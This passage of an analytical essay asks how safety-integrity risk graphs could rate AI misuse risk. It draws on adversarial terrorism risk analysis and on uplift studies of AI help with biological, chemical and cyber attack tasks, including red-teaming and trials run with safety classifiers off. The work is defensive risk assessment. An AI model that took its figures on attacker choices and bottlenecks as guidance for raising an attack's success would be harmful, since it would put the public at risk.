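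Rating the attacker also produces a requirement that testers can check. A company can hire people with the stated skills, give them the stated budget and see whether the safeguard holds. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a claim that there will be 0.4 attempts next year. Rating the attacker also makes it visible that someone has to choose which attacker the safeguard must withstand. For Braband, the railway operator and the safety authority make that choice. At the AI companies, it is mostly the company itself that chooses, which weakens this part of the argument considerably.

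The most persuasive reply is that IEC 61508 controls systematic failures through development practices instead of a measured rate. Braband maintains that an attack is systematic in both its trigger and the flaw it exploits. If so, grading the defence by the quality of its measures treats the attack as functional safety already treats a software fault. Engineers accept "SIL 3" for software on that basis and still compare the risk of the whole plant with a tolerable level.

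That comparison works because the software's SIL is used alongside a demand rate estimated from pumps and valves. For deliberate attacks, the demand rate is unknown, so the precedent supports rating the safeguard but doesn't help estimate W. The rating approach can justify how strong a safeguard should be against a given attacker, but it can't show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Braband seems to concede this in his own combined method. The team first sets the SL by the type of attacker, then places every threat scenario on an agreed matrix of likelihood and impact. If a safety-related scenario is still intolerable, the team has probably chosen the wrong SL. Braband never multiplies the ratings, but the team needs a rough idea of how likely an attack is to check whether it chose the right type of attacker.

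## The case for modelling attackers as people who choose

A team that estimates a rate of attempts, or rates the likely attacker, describes the attacker once, before designing the defence, and keeps that description as the defence improves. A real attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they learn from failure and change target, timing or method in response to the defence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several American specialists in risk analysis argued that a fixed probability describes such a person badly. They wanted to model the attacker's behaviour as a decision, derived from the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources.

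### An event tree with terrorists in it

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk to guide spending on defence. A contractor built it around an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of a hazard and gives each branch a probability. Engineers use such trees to analyse reactor accidents. This one had 18 stages, starting with how often a terrorist group begins an attack and including its choice of target and agent. Dozens of weapons experts supplied the probabilities, even for the terrorists' choices.

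A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment, and its main conclusion was that event trees alone cannot model terrorism (National Academies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, 2008). It objected that the tree treated decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on the consequences. If a new vaccine cut the deaths from one agent by 90%, the tree's probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same.

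In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the committee applied the method to September 11. Experts would have given al-Qaeda a small probability of choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability of choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists picked the target and weapon that best suited their aims, within the constraints they perceived, rather than assigning probabilities to their choices.

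The analogy proves less than it seems to. If experts had spread the probability over 1,000 possible targets, the risk to each would look negligible, but the risks would still add up to the same total. The method goes wrong when someone ranks each scenario separately and ignores the low-risk ones, or when the experts spread the probability evenly over targets that terrorists value very differently.

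The committee suggested converting the event tree into a decision tree. At a chance node, the analyst averages over the branches, weighted by their probabilities, whereas at a decision node the analyst takes the branch that the decision-maker would prefer. Suppose an attacker can use agent X, which would kill 100 people on average, or agent Y, which would kill 1,000, and experts put the chance of X at 80%. Modelling the choice as a chance node gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280 expected deaths, while modelling it as a decision node gives 1,000 if the attacker wants as many deaths as possible.

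The committee also told DHS to delete the two stages it considered most problematic, which covered the frequency of attacks and multiple attacks. This is a serious loss for anyone who needs a SIL, because the frequency of attacks is the W parameter in the risk graph.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Another common calculation in American homeland security is a product of three numbers:

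Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the formula that combines threat, vulnerability and consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. These terms are close to W, P and C in the risk graph, so criticism of the formula also applies to a risk graph for misuse.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that methods based on this formula can fail to direct resources to where they reduce risk most. One reason is that the formula omits correlations between its factors, which can reverse a ranking of risks.

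In an invented example, site X is easy to attack half the time and hard the other half, and attackers can tell which. In the easy periods the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds are both 90%, and in the hard periods both are 10%. Each averages 50%, so the formula, which multiplies the averages, gives a 25% chance of a successful attack. The true figure is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 41%. At site Y both chances are always 60%, which gives 36%. The formula therefore ranks Y as more dangerous, although attackers succeed more often at X. Attackers who choose their moment produce this correlation between the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, so the formula will tend to understate the risk they pose.

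Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk, and argued that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, whether they concern a terrorist or an earthquake. On this view, a probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty and doesn't imply that the attacker acts at random, just as a chess player can reasonably give a 70% chance to a move that an opponent will choose deliberately.

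Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, had served on the 2008 committee. They first argue that an attacker may read the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they look too likely to fail, and carries out the middle one. Another attacker, who doesn't know what would work, copies whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would predict that attacker's choice as accurately as an expert one.

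Both attackers are contrived, and both have to see the analysis. But AI developers publish part of their analysis in safety frameworks and system cards, and anyone can probe a public model's safeguards by sending it requests.

Brown and Cox then keep the analysis secret and let the attacker do some research. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard one plan heavily, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed. The expected deaths below are calculated from their inputs.

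| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Chance of trying A | Chance of trying B | Expected deaths if the defender guards B heavily | Expected deaths if the defender guards both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analyst identifies B as the attacker's best option and spends the whole budget guarding against it. This is the right choice only if the attacker learns nothing useful. Brown and Cox instead recommend a robust decision, in which the defender lists the sets of probabilities that the attacker might act on and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means guarding lightly against both plans.

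They also wrongly describe the last row as the lowest risk to the defender, reasoning that an attacker who learns that neither plan would work doesn't attack. The chance of an attempt does fall, from 100% to 72%. But every attempt then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An AI model that helps people judge whether a plan would work could likewise lower W and raise the risk.

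Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some attackers are much more skilled than others.

| Attackers | Type A attacks | Type A success | Type B attacks | Type B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all, as the defender sees them | 1,100 | 46% | 1,011 | 11% |
| elite | 1,000 | 50% | 11 | 91% |
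| ordinary | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |

Type B is easier for both groups, but the defender concludes that type A is the greater weakness. If better defences against type A push attackers towards type B, the success rate roughly doubles in each group, although the 91% figure is based on only 11 attacks. A team that estimates P from past attacks on a route has the same problem, because the record mixes the difficulty of the route with the skill of the people who used it, and AI can change who uses which route.

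Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would scale up. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both replies are correct, but a counterexample to the formula is not evidence that an alternative predicts attacks better, so part of Ezell's objection still holds.

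### F: attackers who wait

In the vessel example, 8% occupancy lowered the requirement by one SIL. That reduction is justified if the control loop fails at random. A saboteur who can see when the operator walks past will wait for that moment, so someone will be there in close to 100% of attacks.

Attackers don't all need to be well informed for the credit to disappear. Suppose people occupy a building 1% of the time, and a share q of attackers know the timetable and use it, while the rest strike at random. The chance that people are present during an attack is then:

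F = q + (1 − q) × 0.01

This passes the 10% boundary between FA and FB once q exceeds about 9%, so one informed attacker in ten is enough to move the building into FB.

Waiting affects the other parameters too. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker strikes only on a day when the chance of success is at least p. A patient attacker sets p high, and so attacks less often but with a better chance of success, which raises P and lowers W. A team that estimates W from impatient attackers and P from patient ones would be combining values that describe different attackers.

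### W: attempts that follow the chance of success

The risk graph has no link between P and W. A simple way to add one is to let the number of attempts depend on the chance of success:

W = k × P^e

The number of attempts a year can be modelled as W = k × P^e, where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, k is a constant and e is how strongly attackers respond to changes in P. The number of successes a year is then W × P, or k × P^(1+e). If e is 0, the number of attempts is fixed, and a fivefold increase in P means five times as many successes, which is equivalent to 0.7 SILs. If e is 1, attempts rise in proportion to P, and the same increase means 5 × 5 = 25 times as many successes, or 1.4 SILs.

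Any value of e is a guess. In Righetti's estimates for science graduates, AI raises the share who could make the virus elevenfold and doubles the share who would try, which gives an e of roughly 0.3. With that e, a fivefold uplift would multiply successes by about eight.

The attackers' response also changes what a safeguard achieves. The earlier invented example had 0.2 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and 1,000 deaths per success, giving 2 expected deaths a year. With e = 1, an AI model that raises the chance of success to 5% also raises attempts to one a year, so expected deaths rise to 50 a year. Suppose the developer then adds a safeguard that fails on a fraction q of attempts.

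If attackers know how well the safeguard works, they expect a success rate of 1% + 4% × q, so they make fewer attempts. Added deaths are then 16q + 32q² a year. Keeping them below the tolerable 0.06 requires q to be at most about 0.0037, which is in SIL 2.

If attackers don't know about the safeguard, they still make one attempt a year. Even a perfect safeguard then leaves 10 expected deaths a year, because each attempt still has the 1% chance of success it had before. That is 8 more than the baseline and 133 times the tolerable amount. No SIL is high enough, and the developer would do better to publicise the safeguard. Brown and Cox similarly recommend revealing credible information about counterterrorism measures to make attack options look less valuable to terrorists. A pressure trip, by contrast, works equally well whether or not anyone knows about it.

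### P: attackers who switch routes

Suppose two routes lead to the same harm, one succeeding 5% of the time and the other 3%, and a safeguard cuts the first to 0.5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who pick a route at random | 4% | 1.75% |
| Attackers who pick the better route | 5% | 3% |

The safeguard has made one route ten times harder, but the risk from attackers who choose their route falls only by a factor of 1.7. Closing that route completely would not reduce this risk further, because these attackers are already using the other one.

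The best use of a limited budget also depends on whether the threat is random or deliberate. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied a defender with several sites to protect, assuming that each unit of spending has a constant effect at a given site. They found that the defender should concentrate spending where it has the most impact if the hazards are random, but spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic.

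In the example, the safeguard lowers one route's success rate by 4.5 percentage points. If the developer could divide those points freely, it could take 3.25 off the 5% route and 1.25 off the 3% route. Both would then succeed 1.75% of the time, and attackers would gain nothing by switching. Golany and colleagues note that allocating resources proportionally, a common practice, is not optimal against either kind of risk. Dividing the 4.5 points in the ratio 5 to 3 would leave the routes at about 2.2% and 1.3%, and attackers would use the 2.2% route.

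A developer often can't divide its effort this way, because the other route doesn't involve its model. If only the 5% route uses the model, the model contributes only 2 percentage points, since without it the attacker would take the 3% route.

Whether attackers' choice of route matters for the SIL depends on how much the routes differ in success rate. After the safeguard, the results for attackers who pick a route at random and those who pick the best one differ by only a factor of 1.7, or about a quarter of a SIL. But if one route in ten worked 5% of the time and the other nine worked 0.1% of the time, attackers picking at random would succeed about 0.6% of the time and those picking the best route 5% of the time, a difference of nearly one SIL.

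### From a graph to a game

An attacker-defender model replaces the graph's four branches with three steps. The user lists the defender's options, lists the attacks open under each option, and works out which attack the attacker would prefer.

Cox's 2008 article recommends such models, according to the abstract quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses with those responses in mind. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the 2008 report, add a third move. DHS buys defences that are too large to hide, the attacker observes them and attacks as effectively as possible, and DHS then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. They call fixed expert probabilities for the attacker's decisions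 untenable, because the attacker can see the earlier moves and react. In simplified form, they solve:

min over d, max over a, min over m, of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

Here d is a defence that the budget allows, a is an attack and m is a response after the attack. The analyst works backwards, finding the best response to each attack, then the attacker's best choice against each defence, then the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

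Brown and colleagues give a small numerical example with abstract units of damage. The defender can choose any option that fits a budget of 3.

| Defence | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| first option | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| second option | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |

The first option halves the damage from attack 2, but the attacker then uses attack 1. The second option also includes two emergency measures. One reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by one unit each, and the other reduces the damage from attack 2 by two units. In this version the defender must divide its effort between the measures without seeing which attack has happened. Splitting it equally brings the damage from attacks 2 and 3 down to 6.5, and the damage from attack 1 is already 6.

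Brown and colleagues report that officer students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School have used models of this kind in more than a hundred analyses of infrastructure, including electricity grids. This partly answers Ezell's complaint about scale, because it shows that analysts can build and solve the models for real systems, though not that attackers behave as the models predict.

A decision model can still include probabilities. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, distinguish uncertain hazards from adversaries who observe weaknesses and respond to them. Their bioterrorism model treats attackers' and defenders' actions as decisions, and uncertainties such as detection and consequences as chance events. In a model of AI misuse, the attacker's choice of route would be a decision, and the outcome of a difficult laboratory step would be a chance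 event with a probability.

In such a model, an AI developer's defences might be stronger safeguards in one domain, identity checks on every account, or a slower release. The list of attacks would have to include those that use rival models or no AI at all. The output is a ranking of the defences by the harm that remains after attackers respond.

An attacker-defender model doesn't produce a SIL because it lacks W, the rate of attempts. DHS was dividing a budget, and the frequency of attacks largely cancels out when comparing ways to spend it. If attacks become twice as common, the expected loss under every defence doubles and the ranking stays the same. The model can therefore show which of two safeguards to build first, but without W it can't show whether either is good enough.

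### What the model needs to know about attackers

A model of attackers' choices also needs to specify what attackers want. The committee assumed that, roughly, the attacker maximises whatever the defender wants to minimise, and it cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. The attacker in Brown and Cox's example, however, wants only to carry out a successful attack. Suppose an attack on one target has a 0.5% chance of killing 10,000 people and an attack on another has a 5% chance of killing 100. The committee's attacker would choose the first target, where the expected deaths are 50 rather than 5, while Brown and Cox's would choose the second, where the attack is ten times as likely to succeed.

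The committee argued that when attackers' aims are uncertain, it is cautious to assume they want to maximise deaths, because the defender does better than the model predicts if they want something else. This argument works for F, which can't exceed 100%, and for P and C combined, which can't exceed the most damaging option available. It doesn't work for W, which has no upper limit, so assuming the worst doesn't produce a number. An assumption about how attempts respond to success therefore needs evidence about real people.

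Ezell later worked on this problem himself. *Using plural modeling for predicting decisions* (2012), which he co-wrote, includes a list of things an analyst would have to know about an adversary:

- their objectives and the priority of each
- what would trigger them to start an attack, and what kind of success they want
- how realistically they estimate their chances
- how they make decisions, and which type of model predicts this best

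The method combines predictions from several models because the analyst is uncertain about all of these. This information was hard to collect even for al-Qaeda, which had leaders, manuals and a record of attacks. The people who might misuse an AI model are mostly unknown individuals with different aims, so an analyst would need to model a whole population of attackers and estimate how common each type is, which again means estimating rates.

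How realistically attackers judge their chances is a particularly awkward question. An attacker who wrongly believes that the 3% route is the better one will use it, whatever the choice model predicts, and AI might correct the mistake or make it worse. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude gave the GTG-1002 operators bad information by overstating its findings.

Researchers in adversarial risk analysis have tried to relax the assumptions of game theory. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, their method drops the assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's aims and chances and knows that the other knows. But Insua (2009) notes that the analyst still needs some model of how every participant decides, whether from game theory or psychology. The surveillance paper calls estimating the likelihood of other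 people's actions a recurrent problem of decision analysis. The committee wanted to remove the expert guess from the event tree, but this method still requires a guess about the attacker's reasoning.

Brown and Cox's best evidence against expert forecasts also counts against game-theoretic models. They summarise the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as showing that experts' probabilities for what other countries or leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. If so, the same experts' descriptions of an adversary's aims deserve little more trust. Robust decision methods help because the defender needs only a range of possible aims and beliefs, but someone still has to decide what the range includes.

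A game can also miss attacks that nobody has listed. According to a later National Academies report on nuclear plant security, analysts generally don't know whether they have identified every threat. Omissions matter more when attackers choose. Leaving out one of 100 equally likely random causes understates the risk by about 1%, while leaving out the route attackers would prefer can make the whole answer wrong.

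The 2008 committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to win, as an inexpensive way to find overlooked attack routes. It also warned that red teaming only reveals vulnerabilities and doesn't directly support decisions about how to divide a budget. AI developers already hire red teams to attack their safeguards. These teams can show which route a person with certain skills and tools would take, but their members are doing a job, so their behaviour provides almost no evidence about what would make someone else start an attack.

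## Whether remaining bottlenecks can be a stable probability

Red teams show little about why people start attacks, but experiments with red teamers and other volunteers can measure how often people complete the steps. There is therefore better experimental evidence for P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, than for W. But a class on the risk graph also has to stay correct for as long as a developer relies on the safeguard chosen from it.

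In the vessel example, P depends on physical facts, such as the ten minutes before a rupture, which stay the same until someone rebuilds the plant. In misuse, it depends on the attacker's skills, materials, money and time. A new AI model can supply missing knowledge as soon as it is released, and attackers look for ways around the remaining obstacles.

### Several steps eased at once

For an attack with n steps, the chance of success is again the product of the chances at each step, each assuming success at the earlier ones:

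P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Suppose there are six steps, each with a 50% chance, and a model can raise that chance to 70%.

| | Chance of completing all six steps |
|---|---|
| no AI model | 1.6% |
| the model eases one step | 2.2% |
| the model eases all six steps | 11.8% |

Testing the model on a single step would show success rising by a factor of 1.4. Over the whole six-step chain, success rises by a factor of 1.4 to the sixth power, or about 7.5. If the class boundary is at 10%, P moves from PA to PB.

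The last row assumes that the model helps everyone equally. Suppose half the attackers use it well and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half get nothing from it and stay at 50%. If researchers tested everyone on every step, they would measure an average of 70% on each. Yet 27% of attackers would complete all six steps, because 53% of those who use the model well finish and hardly any of the others do. The formula gives the right answer only with each step's conditional probability, which rises from 70% at the first step to 88% at the sixth as the weaker users drop out. This resembles the shared pressure sensor in the plant, where one cause affected two things the engineers had treated as separate.

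An attacker also has to divide limited time among the steps. Suppose a late step works on one try in ten and each try takes ten days. An attacker with 30 days left has a 27% chance of getting through. If a model saves 30 days on earlier steps, the attacker can make six tries and has a 47% chance, even though the model doesn't help with the late step.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks with no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also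 use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA from fragments and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 6.6% baseline by that range gives a P between 1.6% and 17%, which covers both of the graph's standard classes and three of the half-width ones. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the baseline rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

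AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days earlier. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

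If a factor of 1.42 applied independently to each of the three core tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. The same statistical model estimates a factor of only 1.32 for completing all three, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One plausible reason is that AI helped most with cell culture, which over half the participants could manage without it.

A conditional probability from one trial can be wrong as soon as an earlier step becomes easier, because a different group of people then reaches the later steps. Suppose that 60 people in 100 can grow the cells, six can do the harder tasks, and all six are among the 60. If AI raises the 60 to 70, still only six people finish. The success rate among those who reach the harder tasks falls from 10% to 8.6%, although the tasks haven't changed and nobody has become worse at them. A team that kept the old 10% would predict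 seven successes instead of six.

Experts had misjudged the chances too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions of the trial's results from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core sequence were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecast with AI was about five times too high. But cell culture turned out much easier than expected, even though it depends on sterile technique that people usually learn from a mentor. Any risk model that takes its step probabilities from experts could have similar errors.

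Neither 5.2% nor 6.6% is a value of P for a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But they worked only four hours a day with no study at home, and a determined attacker might put in far more time.

### Answers and plans on paper

The measured benefit of AI models was much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were largely of the same generation as in the laboratory trial, where the estimate for a typical task was 1.42. Accuracy on questions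 and success at a bench are different measures, but a team that set P from the computer-based study would overstate how much the models help novices with physical steps.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. P could therefore rise without a new model, as users learn to ask better questions.

Skilled users have taken part in smaller trials. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these critical mistakes on average. Groups of ten averaged 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, whose trial was slightly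 different. Nobody produced a protocol without a critical mistake.

Mythos Preview made about a third fewer mistakes than Opus 4.6, but P depends on the chance of making none. If all 18 points were equally hard and mistakes were independent, the chances of making none would be as follows.

| | Average critical mistakes | Chance of making none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
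| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability | 1.8 | 15% |

Under these assumptions, the step from 6.6 to 4.3 raises the chance 27-fold, and a further step to 1.8 would raise it another 20-fold. In reality, some points probably stop nearly everyone, in which case P stays close to zero through several generations of models and then jumps when one of them solves the last hard point. Either pattern makes it hard to assign a class once and keep it. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

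Anthropic's other trial in the same card asked ten biologists for a full plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. With groups this small, one unusually good participant could change the result. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's later judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, similarly complains that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

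The largest and most recent of these studies is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts. They wrote attack plans for a simulated attacker, who was a lone person with $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological cases. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise plans they had written without it. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model rated each stage and the chance that the whole plan would work. The table gives their ratings for plans written or revised with the model, using the lowest of the expert panels' averages.

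| Type of attack | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemical | 11% | 11% | no |
| biological | 7% | 2.6% | no |
| radiological | 23% | 21% | yes |
| nuclear | 8% | not part of the scenario | no |

If a team used the chance of delivery as P, chemical and radiological attacks would be in PB and the other two in PA. Three of the four figures lie within three percentage points of the boundary, and all four are opinions about plans that nobody carried out. A different panel of experts could easily reverse three of the classifications.

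P can change even when a study finds no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues count an increase only if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scale, which for a likelihood means ten percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5%, the fivefold efficacy uplift in the earlier invented example, would not qualify. They also require improvement in both plans written from scratch and revised plans. In at least one type of attack, the two comparisons moved significantly in opposite directions, so P also depends on when the attacker starts using the model.

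Human trials in cybersecurity are scarcer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice with a set of AI hacking tools to 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier. With only one participant, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the participant's talent. Most evidence on cyberattacks comes from testing models without a human attacker, or from asking experts what each step costs.

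### A bottleneck as a share of the cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) defines a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. To find bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed an attacker with the skills of a typical Google specialist and no AI tools. The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and added direct expenses.

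| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| building the attack tools | 9 | 36% |
| researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| achieving the goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| exploiting the weakness | 4 | 10% |
| delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| controlling them remotely | 3 | 6% |
| installing them | 2 | 3% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Achieving the goal cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 excluding the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

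The researchers also analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff. The attempts covered every phase of an attack, from looking up published vulnerabilities to writing phishing messages and automating data theft, and the researchers used them to choose seven typical kinds of attack. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and 30% on writing malicious programs, but only 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

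Speed and scale would mostly raise W. But saved time also raises P if attackers spend it on the steps that still fail, as in the example with the ten-day tries.

The paper's conclusion also became outdated quickly. Within eight months of its publication, Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign, in which it estimates that AI did most of the work. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. By September, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

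### Cost or probability

Murray and colleagues think that likelihood can identify bottlenecks as well as cost can, and that it may work across more kinds of risk. Likelihood is clearly the better fit for the risk graph, because P is a probability. The 10% rule would flag three months of routine programming, which is expensive but almost certain to work. It might miss the search for someone willing to sell a controlled material, which is cheap but nearly always fails.

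The rule has another problem when AI lowers costs. Suppose an attack has four phases, and a model cuts the cost of the first by 90%.

| Phase | Cost before | Share before | Cost after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 60% | $6,000 | 13% |
| 2 | $25,000 | 25% | $25,000 | 54% |
| 3 | $9,000 | 9% | $9,000 | 20% |
| 4 | $6,000 | 6% | $6,000 | 13% |

Before the change, only phases 1 and 2 were bottlenecks. Afterwards all four phases are, even though phase 1 is now cheap and phases 3 and 4 cost the same as before. The attack as a whole is 54% cheaper.

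Cost is still useful because testers can measure the time and money a task takes far more often than they can observe a rare success, and they can repeat the measurement for each new model. Cost also shows which attackers can afford to try. If attackers' budgets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1,000 to $1 million, a third of them could afford the attack if it cost $100,000, and about 45% could if it cost $46,000. Turning cost into P this way requires knowing attackers' budgets, just as Clymer and colleagues needed to know how many days attackers would spend. A team could use cost to notice that a step has changed and then estimate the new probability separately.

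### How soon a value expires

How long a value of P stays valid depends on how fast models improve at the steps and how wide the classes are. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the chance of success at each of six steps by 1.1. P rises by a factor of 1.1^6, or about 1.8. A value in the middle of a half-width class reaches the upper edge after one generation, while a value in the middle of a tenfold class takes two. Anthropic released system cards for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. If each counted as a generation, a half-width class would last two or three months and a tenfold class about five.

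The improvement of a tenth is an assumption, and physical steps may improve more slowly. Other evidence also suggests months rather than years, at least for knowledge. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year on a virology troubleshooting test. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

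Laboratory trials can't keep up with this pace. Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models were released while the trial was running. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public, so the best laboratory evidence now concerns models more than a year old.

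Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers less of an obstacle than finding people who can run one. The proposal seems reasonable, but benchmarks can only show that an estimate needs updating. OpenAI's o3, which was available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, yet participants with access to it and rival models completed no more of the core sequence than those without. Gupta and colleagues expect their scoring rules and thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve, so a trial every six months would also have to repeat some old conditions to keep its results comparable.

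A team can save work by separating the steps that AI changes quickly from those it hardly affects, and tying each to its own events.

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| a stronger model, or new tools built on an existing one | steps that depend on knowledge, planning or software |
| six months since the last human trial | how much help people actually get from the models |
| a new source of a material, or a new control on it | the chance of obtaining it |
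| a real attack or near miss that got past a hard step | that step and all later ones |

The division isn't perfect, because making an early step easier changes who reaches the later ones. An estimate should therefore name the model, the kind of attacker, the route and the date, and the team should choose the class from the upper end of the range. For the laboratory trial, the upper end is 17%, which puts it in class PB.

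A developer could avoid the schedule by putting every misuse hazard in PB permanently. This raises the requirement by at most one SIL in the standard graph, since P has only two classes. The graph's output would then not change with efficacy uplift, but it would also never depend on a bottleneck that a new model had already removed.

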